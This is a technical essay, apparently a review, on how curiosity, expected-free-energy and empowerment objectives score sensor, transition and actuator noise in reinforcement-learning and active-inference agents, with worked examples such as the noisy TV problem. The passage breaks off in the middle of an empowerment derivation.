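# How curiosity, expected free energy and empowerment agents respond to noise

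## The objectives, and where randomness can enter

Intrinsic motivation in an artificial agent is a drive that a designer builds in, in place of a reward for completing some outside task. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) compares an intrinsically motivated student, who does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting, with one who does it for the grade. Intrinsic motivation is useful for artificial agents because outside rewards are often sparse. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a common test for learning agents, an agent earns points only after a long run of correct moves. An agent that tries moves at random almost never earns any, so it has almost no reward to learn from.

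Researchers have done sustained work on three families of objective. Curiosity sends an agent towards what it predicts badly or could still learn. Expected free energy comes from active inference, a theory of how organisms perceive and act, and combines a preference for particular outcomes with a preference for informative ones. Empowerment sends an agent to places where its actions have reliable effects that it can sense. All three depend on probabilities, so randomness in the world changes their values.

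Suppose such an agent is in a room with a television showing static, and it can stay and watch or leave. No frame helps predict the next one. If the agent's reward is its own prediction error, it stays, because its predictions keep failing. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first designed a controller that earned reward whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction. He expected the controller to become "bored" with a situation and move on as the model improved and the reward there ran out. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) then pointed out that in a world with real randomness, the model keeps making errors at the random parts, so the controller keeps earning reward there although the model will never improve. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (Schmidhuber,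 2007) describes an agent watching a screen full of white noise and, at the opposite extreme, an agent that always sits in the dark and sees nothing change, neither of which discovers anything.

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi arrived at a similar television example through their work on visual attention. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* recounts their "snow-screen paradox", in which a viewer turns on a television and sees random pixel patterns. Each pattern is extremely surprising by the usual measure of improbability, yet the viewer learns little from it. By 2018 the thought experiment was widely known. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) observes that a coin flip would attract an agent rewarded for prediction error just as a noisy television would.

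### Basic terms

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) uses a small T-shaped maze with a reward in the left or right arm and a cue in a separate spot that points to the correct arm. This maze illustrates most of the vocabulary.

The *hidden state* $s$ is the condition of the world that the agent infers rather than sees directly, such as which arm holds the reward. An *observation* $o$ is what the sensors deliver, such as a cue pointing left. An *action* $a$ is a move the agent can make, such as going to the cue. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions ("go to the arm that the cue indicates"), but in active inference it is a planned sequence of actions ("go to the cue, then to the left arm").

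*Entropy* is the average unpredictability of a random variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero.

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

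$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average entropy remaining in $Y$ once $X$ is known. At the right spot in the maze, the cue carries 1 bit of information about the reward's position. Everywhere else, the cue reading is a fair coin flip, so it still has 1 bit of entropy but zero mutual information with the reward's position. Television static has much more entropy, and it also carries no information about anything else in the house.

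### Uncertainty that data removes, and uncertainty that it does not

An observer who tosses a coin of unknown bias enough times can learn the bias as precisely as they like, but still cannot tell how the next toss will land. Uncertainty about the bias is *epistemic*, which means that more data would remove it. The uncertainty that remains about the next toss once the bias is known is *aleatoric*, and no amount of data removes it.

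Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The first toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An observer who knew the bias would still face 0.72 bits on average, and the remaining 0.28 bits come from not knowing it. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, not knowing the bias adds less than 0.01 bits to the entropy of the next toss, and the coin's own randomness contributes about 0.88. That is more than the earlier 0.72 because the earlier figure averaged over all possible coins, including some that almost always land on the same side. The part that shrinks is the mutual information between the next toss and the bias. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, can therefore treat epistemic uncertainty as the information an agent expects to gain from its next observation.

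An agent cannot easily tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by its own prediction errors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues list four causes of high error in their paper on random network distillation, a method that rewards an agent for errors on a prediction task with no randomness in it. First, the predictor may have seen too few similar examples. Second, the target may be random. Third, the predictor may lack necessary information or be too simple for the target. Fourth, training may have failed to find the best predictor available. Only the first is a reason to explore. Only the second is aleatoric in the strict sense, but the agent can find the third indistinguishable from it. For example, a screen showing the output of a deterministic random-number generator contains no randomness, but a small neural network can predict it no better than static.

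### Where noise can enter

van Oostrum and colleagues build the agent's model of the world from two conditional distributions, apart from a starting belief. The first, $p(s'\mid s,a)$, gives the probability of the next hidden state after an action. The second, $p(o\mid s)$, gives the probability of an observation in a given hidden state. Randomness can sit in either, and it matters whether the agent's own action is involved.

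*Sensor noise* is randomness in the observation once the hidden state is fixed. A dirty camera lens produces it, and the T-maze has it too, since an agent in the correct arm sees the reward with probability 0.98.

*Transition noise* is randomness in how the hidden state of the surroundings changes. Deepak Pathak and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), give the example of an agent watching tree leaves move in a breeze. Even if the agent sees the leaves perfectly, it can't predict how they will move, and their movement doesn't affect it.

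*Actuator noise* is transition noise that affects the agent's own actions. For example, a robot tries to turn left, but three times in ten its wheels slip and it goes straight on. This weakens the link between the action the agent chooses and what happens next.

Randomness that the agent itself triggers is harder to classify. An agent might have a remote control whose only button picks a random channel. Unlike a slipping wheel, the button works every time, but the picture it brings up is random. The agent can also get a new picture whenever it likes. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) calls this "action-triggered noise" and distinguishes it from the "state noise" of a television that is already on.

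Pathak and colleagues divide everything that can change an agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that affect it, and things that it neither controls nor is affected by. They propose that the agent should predict only the first two. This would exclude the leaves but not the random channel, because the agent changes the channel by pressing a button on the remote control.

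Static on the television screen can be modeled as either sensor noise or transition noise. If the hidden state includes only whether the television is on, each frame is random given the state, so the noise belongs to the sensor. If the hidden state also includes the pattern on the screen, the camera captures that pattern exactly, and the noise belongs to the transitions. The agent receives the same frames either way, so the choice doesn't affect objectives that depend only on forecasts of the next observation. It does affect objectives that refer to hidden states, such as expected free energy.

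### The objectives in one formula each

**Prediction error.** The reward at time $t$ is the squared distance between what the agent forecast and what it then saw:

$$r_t = \lVert f(o_t,a_t) - \phi(o_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecaster, which keeps learning, and $\phi$ is an encoding of the observation, in the simplest case the raw pixels. The usual reference is Schmidhuber (1991), *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, although Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first version to 1990. To address the flaw he found, he rewarded improvement in the forecasts instead of their error, an idea now called learning progress.

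**Information gain.** The reward is the distance that an observation, or a set of observations $D$, moves the agent's beliefs:

$$IG = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta\mid D)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average log ratio between two distributions, and it is zero only when they are the same. Here $\theta$ may stand for the parameters of the agent's model, such as the bias of the coin, or for a hidden state, such as the arm with the reward. Schmidhuber's 2010 review dates the use of this divergence as a reward to 1995. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2009) uses it to measure surprise, so data count as surprising only if they substantially change an observer's beliefs, however rare the data are. An agent that must choose before the data arrive uses the expected value of the divergence, which equals the mutual information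 between the observation and $\theta$.

**Expected free energy.** The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed this objective in the 2010s as the rule by which active inference agents choose policies. For a policy $\pi$, and for one future time step, it is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[p(o\mid s)]\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\Vert\,p_C(o)\big)$$

where $q$ stands for what the agent believes will happen under the policy and $p_C$ for the observations it prefers. The first term is *ambiguity*, the expected sensor noise, and the second is *risk*, the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes. The agent favours policies with a low $G$. van Oostrum and colleagues show that the same quantity can be rewritten as a reward for preferred observations plus a reward for information gain about hidden states, both with a minus sign in front.

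**Empowerment.** Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its own later observations:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t;O_{t+1}\mid s)$$

Engineers who study telephone lines call this maximum a channel capacity. It is the maximum over everything the agent could do, so an agent can be highly empowered while standing still. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that the agent must be able both to influence the world and to sense that influence, and that its empowerment is zero if it lacks either ability. They also note that empowerment, unlike curiosity, gives no incentive to explore, so an agent with a great deal of control over its environment has no reason to learn more about it, even if it knows little.

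### Why the forecast error never reaches zero

The behaviour of the first objective in front of static follows from a piece of elementary statistics. Let the next observation $o'$ be a single number and let $\hat o$ be the forecast, made before $o'$ arrives. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(o'-\hat o)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(o') + \big(\mathbb{E}[o']-\hat o\big)^2$$

The first term on the right is the noise variance and the second is the model's error. The cross term is zero because the deviations of $o'$ from its mean average to zero. Learning can reduce the second term to zero but cannot change the first.

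Let a pixel be black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best forecast is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. Always forecasting white is right half the time and gives an average squared error of 0.5, of which 0.25 is noise and 0.25 comes from the poor forecast. Training removes the second part, but the agent still gets 0.25 per pixel for as long as it watches. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses this arithmetic in a test world, a 30-by-30 grid. Half of the grid shows a new pattern of 200 random black or white pixels at every visit, so the distance between forecast and observation there cannot fall below $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5$, or about 7.07. In the other half, each cell's picture is predictable, so the reward for visiting it fades as the model learns.

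Mavor-Parker and colleagues split the model's error once more, into *bias*, the part that would remain on average over many possible training histories, and *variance*, the part that depends on which data the model happened to see. In their view, a curious agent should seek variance, since experience reduces it. But the agent observes only the total error, which noise can make large even when there is nothing left to learn.

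Some agents use the negative log-probability of the observation, $-\log p(o')$, in place of a squared distance, with much the same outcome. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an agent with a perfect model then receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the transition. The two versions can still differ in how attractive they make a given source of noise. A pixel that is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51 has a variance of only 0.0001, but its entropy is one bit, the same as for a pixel that is equally likely to be black or white.

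The same test applies to the other objectives. It compares two situations that differ only in the amount of noise, whether at the sensor, in the surroundings, in the actuator or in a device the agent can set off, to see whether the score rises, falls or stays the same. Active inference agents minimise $G$, so their score is $-G$. For prediction error on raw observations, the formula above almost gives the answer. Once the model has learned what it can, any noise that spreads out the next observation raises the score, wherever it comes from. Information gain depends on what the beliefs are about. Watching static gives the agent no information about the bias of a coin in the next room, but if the hidden state includes the pattern on the screen, every frame gives the agent new information about that state.

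## How expected free energy scores noisy sensors and random events

Expected free energy $G$ is the sum of ambiguity and risk. Noise can raise $G$, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the randomness is in the sensor or in the world it measures, and on what the agent prefers.

### Two forms of one score

Risk is an average log ratio, so it splits into two pieces:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\Vert\,p_C(o)\big) = -H[q(o\mid\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log p_C(o)\big]$$

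The first piece is minus the entropy of the observations that the agent predicts. The second is large when the agent expects to see things it does not prefer. Adding the ambiguity and putting the two entropies together gives

$$G(\pi) = -\Big(H[q(o\mid\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[p(o\mid s)]\big]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log p_C(o)\big]$$

The large bracket is the mutual information between state and observation, or how much the agent expects to learn about the state from the observation. In active inference, this is called the *epistemic value* of the policy. The *pragmatic value* is the average of $\log p_C(o)$, which is high when the agent expects to see what it prefers. So $G$ is minus the sum of epistemic and pragmatic value.

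The predicted entropy $H[q(o\mid\pi)]$ is part of both the epistemic value and the risk. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* therefore describes exploration and goal-seeking as overlapping drives rather than separate, additive ones. A policy with an unpredictable result scores well on this shared term, whether the term is counted as a gain in information or as a reduction in risk.

Ambiguity counts only sensor noise because it averages $H[p(o\mid s)]$, the entropy of observations given the hidden state. The randomness of the transitions is in $q(s\mid\pi)$, which supplies the weights for the average. Suppose an agent is equally likely to land in either of two well-lit rooms. It has one bit of uncertainty about which room it will be in, but its ambiguity is zero. If one of the rooms is dark and the camera there returns black or grey at random, the ambiguity is half a bit, because the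 agent expects to be in the dark room half the time. Transition noise can change the ambiguity only by changing how often the agent visits states with noisy sensors. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, compare reducing ambiguity to switching on a light in the dark.

Actuator noise can also raise epistemic value. A robot whose wheels slip 30% of the time has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about where its next move will take it. If it can see its position perfectly, its ambiguity is zero and its epistemic value is 0.88 bits, compared with zero for a robot whose wheels never slip. An active inference agent with no preference about where it ends up would therefore choose the slipping wheels, whereas empowerment falls when actions become unreliable.

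### Preferences over outcomes and over states

Risk can also be measured over hidden states rather than outcomes. An agent that prefers to see "20 degrees" on a thermometer has a preference over outcomes, while an agent that prefers the room to be at 20 degrees has a preference over states. The two preferences hardly differ with a good thermometer, but they do with a broken one, which can read 20 degrees while the room is cold.

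Da Costa and colleagues start from the version over states:

$$G_S(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid\pi)\,\Vert\,p_C(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[p(o\mid s)]\big]$$

The ambiguity is the same as before. If the preferred outcomes are the ones that the preferred states would produce through the agent's own sensors, then the two risks have an exact relation:

$$\text{risk over states} = \text{risk over outcomes} + \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\Vert\,p_C(s\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

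The last term measures how far the agent's beliefs about the state after an observation would be from those it would hold if it were already in its preferred states. This term cannot be negative, so the version over states is never smaller than the version over outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues switch to outcomes by assuming that the term is close to zero. They consider this most useful when the agent does not yet know its model of the world, because it then has no settled hidden states to prefer.

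### A quiet room, static and a random channel

The numbers in this illustrative example come from the formulas above, not from a published experiment. An agent can see eight different pictures, one of which is a blank wall. It chooses among three policies: staying in a quiet room, watching static, or watching a television that jumps to a random channel. In the quiet room it always sees the blank wall. In front of the static it sees one of the eight pictures at random, whatever the hidden state. In front of the television the hidden state is the channel. Each channel has its own picture, which the agent sees perfectly. The model has ten hidden states: the quiet room, the room with static, and eight channels. All scores are in bits, and lower is better.

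Suppose first that the agent likes all eight pictures equally, so its preferences are flat. The quiet room has no ambiguity, but its risk is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, because the agent expects a single picture while its preferences are spread evenly over eight. Static has no risk, because its pictures are spread as evenly as the preferences, but it has 3 bits of ambiguity. The random channel has neither risk nor ambiguity, so it scores 0, against 3 for the other two, and the agent chooses it.

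The other form gives the same scores for a different reason. With flat preferences, every picture has a pragmatic value of −3 bits, so the policies differ only in epistemic value. The agent learns nothing about the hidden state from the quiet room or from static, but it learns 3 bits from the random channel because it finds out which channel is on. It therefore has no reason to avoid static and a strong reason to watch a machine that produces new random events for it to observe.

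| Preferences | Quiet room | Static | Random channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight pictures equal | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All ten hidden states equal | 3.32 | 6.32 | 0.32 |
| Blank wall 0.93, other pictures 0.01 each | 0.10 | 5.83 | 2.83 |

With flat preferences over hidden states, the quiet room and static no longer tie. Each leads to a single state, so each has a risk of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Static also has 3 bits of ambiguity, which a lower risk no longer offsets. The random channel spreads the agent over eight of the ten states, so its risk is only 0.32 bits, and it still has the lowest expected free energy.

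A strong enough preference for quiet changes the ranking. If the agent prefers the blank wall with probability 0.93, the quiet room's penalty is only $-\log_2 0.93$, about 0.10 bits. In front of static or the random channel, seven pictures in eight have a preferred probability of 0.01 each, and the average penalty is 5.83 bits. Subtracting the random channel's 3 bits of epistemic value lowers its score to 2.83. If the other seven pictures share the remaining probability equally, the quiet room beats the random channel once the blank wall's share is above about 0.61. An agent that prefers the blank wall five times as much as any other picture (0.42 against 0.08) still chooses the random channel.

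These scores also depend on how the designer defines the model. If the hidden state includes the pattern on the screen, static becomes another random channel, and its score with flat outcome preferences falls from 3 to 0. A designer who wants the agent to ignore static has to leave the pattern out of the hidden state, but a learning system that builds its own hidden states may include it.

### Linear models with Gaussian noise

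Engineers often model a vehicle or a chemical plant as a linear-Gaussian system, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state plus bell-curve noise, and the sensor reading is a linear function of the state plus its own bell-curve noise. Such systems are usually controlled by *additive control*, where the action shifts the state by some amount. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* describes expected free energy as an objective constructed to elicit information-seeking behaviour, but Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021) proved in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models* that it does not produce this behaviour in linear-Gaussian systems.

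Their argument is easiest to follow when the state is a single number and the sensor reads it directly. The epistemic value is then

$$I(s;o\mid\pi) = \tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{V}{R}\Big), \qquad V = B^2V_{\text{prev}} + Q + U$$

Here $R$ is the variance of the sensor noise and $V$ is the variance of the agent's predicted state. $V$ is the sum of the agent's earlier uncertainty $V_{\text{prev}}$ multiplied by the square of the transition factor $B$, the transition noise $Q$, and the variance $U$ of the control signal. The formula does not include the predicted position, so changing the position with an additive action does not change the epistemic value unless some actions are noisier than others.

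In the first simulation, the state has two dimensions and the agent maximizes only epistemic value. Pushing the state by 1 or by 10 in each direction gives the same 1.386 nats. A control signal with more variance gives 1.609 nats, regardless of the push's size. (The paper gives the larger variance as 3, but its formula would then yield 1.79 nats; the printed figure corresponds to a variance of 2. The conclusion is the same either way.) So this agent can raise its epistemic value only by choosing the less reliable actuator.

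With *multiplicative control*, the action instead selects the factor $B$ itself, so it changes how much the agent's existing uncertainty grows or shrinks. In the second simulation, the agent could multiply the state by 0.1, 1, 10 or 100, and the epistemic values of these actions were 0.698, 1.099, 4.625 and 9.211 nats. Koudahl and colleagues regard this as meaningful exploration, on the principle that an agent learns most where it knows least. It can also be described less favorably: the agent increases its own uncertainty about the state and then scores well for observing the result, much as it does with the random channel.

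With the full objective, the difference between the two kinds of control disappears. The ambiguity of a linear-Gaussian model is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e R)$ per dimension, which depends only on the sensor noise, so only the risk differs between policies. Minimising risk alone is an existing control-engineering method called KL control. In a third simulation, the agent started around 1 in each dimension, preferred observations around 3 with a variance of 3, and could multiply the state by 1, 2, 3 or 4. Multiplying by 3 would have centred the predicted observation on the goal but raised its variance to 11, well above the preferred 3. The agent instead multiplied by 2 and stopped short of the goal, with $G$ at 3.48 nats against 4.21 for multiplying by 3. The ambiguity was 2.84 nats in all four cases.

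Koudahl and colleagues conclude that agents with the full objective show no epistemic drive "under any circumstances", but their table shows that the epistemic value in that simulation rose from 1.10 nats for the smallest factor to 2.89 for the largest. The predicted entropy inside the epistemic value cancelled against the same entropy inside the penalty for missing the goal. This left the ambiguity, which was constant and so could not distinguish between policies.

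Noise in the transitions still affects what such an agent does. When the predicted mean is on target, the risk per dimension is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\ln\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_q^2} - 1 + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_C^2}\Big)$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of the predicted observations and $\sigma_C^2$ the variance of the preferred ones. This is smallest when the two are equal. In the last simulation of Koudahl and colleagues, two additive actions both reached the goal, and the less noisy one won by 0.11 nats because the predictions were already more spread out than the preferences. Had the agent preferred a variance of 10, the formula would have favoured the noisier action, with a risk of 0.19 nats against 0.32. The agent seeks or avoids actuator noise according to how much variety it prefers.

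The paper opens with the example of an agent in a windy arena. Koudahl and colleagues say that an agent that maximises entropy would go where the wind is strongest, while one that maximises mutual information would go where the air is calm, because its measurements are better there. This is right if the wind disturbs only the measurements. But they describe a wind that pushes the agent around, which is transition noise if the agent's position is the hidden state. With unit variances everywhere, the epistemic value in calm air is 0.55 nats. Raising the sensor noise variance to 4 lowers it to 0.20, while raising the transition noise variance to 4 increases it to 0.90. By their formula, an agent that maximises mutual information would therefore move towards wind that pushes it around and away from wind that blurs its readings.

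The proof does not depend on the transitions, so it covers agents whose model of the dynamics is a neural network, as long as the sensor is linear with fixed Gaussian noise. It does not cover nonlinear sensors or sensors whose noise varies from place to place.

### Sensor noise that changes with the state

Real sensors often work better in some places than in others. A camera works badly in the dark, and a radio signal weakens with distance. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, keeps the linear dynamics, the linear sensor and the additive control, and changes only the variance of the sensor noise, which becomes a function $R(x)$ of the state $x$.

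His smallest example has one dimension. The agent is at 0 with a variance of 1, the transition adds another 1, and so the predicted variance is 2 whichever action it takes. It can stay at 0 or move to 2. With fixed sensor noise, both actions have the same epistemic value. Now let $R(x) = 1 + x^2$, so that the sensor gets worse away from the origin. At 0 the noise variance is 1, and at 2 it is 5:

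$$\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\tfrac{2}{1}\Big)\approx 0.55 \text{ nats}, \qquad \tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\tfrac{2}{5}\Big)\approx 0.17 \text{ nats}$$

Staying put provides about three times as much information as moving. The agent also gives its next reading a weight of 2/3 if it stays and 2/7 if it moves.

The two actions differ in ambiguity by $\tfrac12\ln 5$, or 0.80 nats, which is about twice their difference in epistemic value. The predicted entropy in the risk term offsets the other 0.42 nats, because a noisier sensor makes the predicted observations more spread out. The difference in ambiguity alone therefore overstates how strongly the agent avoids the noisier sensor.

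Corva proves the general version under mild conditions, chiefly that the sensor has no redundant channels and that the agent's actions can reach places where the noise differs. Under these conditions, no filter with noise settings fixed in advance can reproduce the agent's beliefs, and with a single sensor channel the epistemic value always varies between policies. With several channels, the epistemic value stays constant if one channel improves at exactly the rate at which another gets worse, because the agent then learns the same amount everywhere, though about different things. He connects the result to the *dual effect*, which the control theorists Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse defined in 1974, in which an action changes both the state and how well the controller will know it.

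He also ran two simulated agents in a continuous version of the T-maze. Both had a cue sensor, but only one modelled the cue as becoming sharp near a particular spot. Both set off towards the arm that their prior belief favoured. The agent with the variable sensor read the cue, learned that the reward was in the other arm, and crossed the maze. The other agent stayed. The cue was on the way to the favoured arm, so going there is weak evidence of curiosity. When Corva moved the cue off the path, information pulled the agent towards it by 1.72 nats and preferences pulled it away by 4.49, so its first move still followed its preferences. The agent planned only one step ahead, and he leaves open whether a longer plan would make the detour worthwhile.

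The size of the effect is uncertain. When noise depends on the state, the agent's exact beliefs are no longer Gaussian, so Corva uses a Gaussian approximation that evaluates $R$ at the predicted mean. He mentions an alternative, averaging $R over the states the agent thinks possible. In his own example that average is 3 for staying and 7 for moving, which gives epistemic values of about 0.26 and 0.13 nats. Staying is still better, but its advantage shrinks from 0.38 nats to 0.13. He does not settle whether the exact beliefs would depend on the agent's actions in the same way. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its theorem covers a simpler model than the maze he simulated. The scalar calculation is easy to check by hand, though, and it agrees with the general rule that ambiguity affects choices only when some policies lead to better sensors than others.

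### Which formula is the right one?

Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, describes the agent's response to noise differently. He writes expected free energy as the entropy of future observations minus the information gain about hidden states, and concludes that agents minimising it prefer observations that are "both informative and predictable". If the observations are rewards, the agents will also favour actions with less variable results.

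This holds for the version of the formula he starts from, which uses the agent's own prediction of what it will see in place of a separate preference. Predicted and preferred outcomes are then the same, so the risk is zero and only the ambiguity remains. In the example with the eight pictures, the quiet room would score 0, static 3 and the random channel 0. The random channel scores 0 because it is 3 bits informative and 3 bits unpredictable, and the two cancel. So this kind of agent avoids static but is indifferent to randomness that it can see clearly.

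Once preferences are separate from predictions, expected free energy no longer favors predictable outcomes in general. The pragmatic value is an average over outcomes, so variation alone does not lower it. Gershman also discusses this second reading, in which the log of the preferred probability acts as a utility, and calls it potentially "just Bayesian decision theory in disguise". Both versions still favor gaining information.

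Researchers still dispute whether preferences should be over outcomes or states. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues collected four formulas from the literature and asked whether a single definition could yield them all. Two are the forms derived above, with preferences over outcomes, and a third has preferences over states. The fourth is the sum of two terms, minus the entropy of the predicted states and an expected energy. This formula plainly makes transition noise attractive, since a wider spread of states directly lowers the first term.

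They found that neither candidate for the basic definition is fully satisfactory. One can recover the other three formulas from risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, two of them only as upper bounds, but nobody has yet derived this definition from more basic assumptions. Risk over states plus ambiguity does have such a derivation. A 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston derives it from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states. But with this definition, the two formulas with outcomes are only lower bounds, and making a lower bound small does not make the quantity above it small.

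Sensor noise also limits what an agent can consistently want to see. Champion and colleagues consider a sensor with two readings that shows the right one 60% of the time. An agent that wants to see the first reading 80% of the time would need preferred states with "probabilities" of 2 and −1, which is impossible. Even an agent that is always in the first state sees the first reading only 60% of the time, so any preference outside the range from 40% to 60% contradicts its own model of the sensor. They point out that this is a problem for the derivations and for agents that have preferences over both states and readings. Programs that use only one kind of preference work without trouble.

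Karl Friston and colleagues proposed in 2023 that all the formulas agree in systems with almost no random fluctuations. For discrete states, this requires every state to produce its own distinct observation. The formulas are therefore guaranteed to agree only where there is no sensor noise to score. Champion and colleagues accept the result but want an account that also covers uncertain sensors.

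Champion and colleagues leave it to future experiments whether agents would behave differently under the two definitions, but the example with eight pictures shows that they can. Suppose the quiet room, the room with static and the channel with the blank wall each have a preferred probability of 0.02, and the other seven channels share the remaining 0.94. If the television with the channels is broken, the agent has to choose between the quiet room and static. Scored by the outcomes that these preferences imply, static has the lower score, 3.08 bits against 4.56 for the quiet room, so the agent watches static. Scored by states, the quiet room has the lower score, 5.64 bits against 8.64, so the agent chooses the quiet room. The choices differ because static often shows the pictures the first agent prefers but never gets the second agent to the channels it prefers.

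### Are these agents ambiguity-averse?

Active inference agents with preferences over states are averse to ambiguity from sensor noise, since every bit of ambiguity adds a full bit to the score. The same is true of agents that use Gershman's first version, where the ambiguity is the whole score. Agents with preferences over outcomes are not always averse to ambiguity. They are indifferent between static and a blank wall when they like all pictures equally, and they choose static when they dislike the blank wall enough.

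The description also omits that expected free energy agents seek some kinds of noise. When their preferences are weak, they are drawn to random events that they can observe clearly. The word "ambiguity" does not cover this, because clear observation makes the ambiguity zero. It would be more accurate to say that these agents avoid noise that hides the state and are drawn to noise that visibly changes it, unless their preferences outweigh the information they would gain.

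The term "ambiguity" can also cause confusion because in economics, ambiguity aversion usually means a dislike of bets with unknown odds. Active inference agents that learn their own model tend to favor such bets. Da Costa and colleagues divide epistemic value into *salience*, the information gained about hidden states, and *novelty*, the information gained about the model's parameters, and unknown odds are a source of novelty because the agent can learn them.

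Suppose the agent knows the quiet room but has never watched static, and considers every possible set of odds for the eight pictures equally likely. The first frame is then expected to give about 0.52 bits of information about those odds. With flat preferences over outcomes, static scores 2.48 and the quiet room scores 3. Lower is better, so the agent goes to watch the static. After a hundred frames, if the pictures have come up about equally often, the next frame is expected to give less than 0.05 bits, and static scores almost the same as the quiet room.

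## How empowerment scores unreliable actions and sensors

An active inference agent with weak preferences will watch a television that jumps to random channels, because each jump is a new event that it can see clearly. The same television gives an empowerment agent very little. Empowerment counts variety in the agent's observations only where the agent's own choice of action accounts for it, as the two-entropy form of the definition makes plain:

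$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big]$$

$S'$ is what the agent observes after acting. The first entropy measures the variety of outcomes that the agent can bring about from state $s$, and the second measures the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe the difference as the logarithm of the effective number of next states that the agent can induce. A difference of two bits therefore corresponds to four actions whose outcomes can always be told apart.

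Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does, so Salge and colleagues use it to score states. The agent calculates the empowerment of each state it might reach next. For each possible action, it averages these values, weighted by how likely the action is to lead to each state, and then takes the action with the highest average.

### Counting outcomes, and the algorithm for noisy worlds

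In a deterministic world every action has one outcome, so $H(S'\mid A,s)$ is zero. Empowerment is then the largest possible $H(S')$. The agent achieves this by reaching every possible outcome equally often, which makes empowerment the logarithm of the number of those outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues first tried this in a 10-by-10 maze where the agent could move in four directions or stand still. Over five steps, a cell's empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent could reach between 11 and 46 cells, depending on where it started.

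The probabilities $p(a)$ matter when several actions do the same thing. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent tried all of them equally often, the mutual information would be about 0.05 nats, which suggests almost no control. The maximum over $p(a)$ is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent has two distinct choices.

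With noise, nobody can simply count, and the usual method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It needs the probability $p(s'\mid a)$ of every outcome after every action, and proceeds as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out how often each outcome would occur overall, $p(s')=\sum_a p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)$.
3. Score each action by how far its outcomes stand out from that overall mixture, $d_a=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\log\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$.
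4. Multiply each action's probability by $e^{d_a}$ (or $2^{d_a}$ if the scores are in bits) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Take the average score, $\sum_a p(a)\,d_a$, as the current estimate of empowerment, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a robot's right turn always works, but its left turn works seven times in ten and otherwise takes it right as well. With equal probabilities, the right turn scores 0.62 bits and the left turn 0.37, for an average of 0.493. One update moves the probabilities to 0.54 and 0.46 and the estimate to 0.502. The process settles at 0.58 and 0.42, where both turns score 0.504 bits. The unreliable turn remains in use, only somewhat less often. For this kind of choice, between one action that never fails and another that produces the first one's outcome with probability $\varepsilon$, the answer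 also has a closed form:

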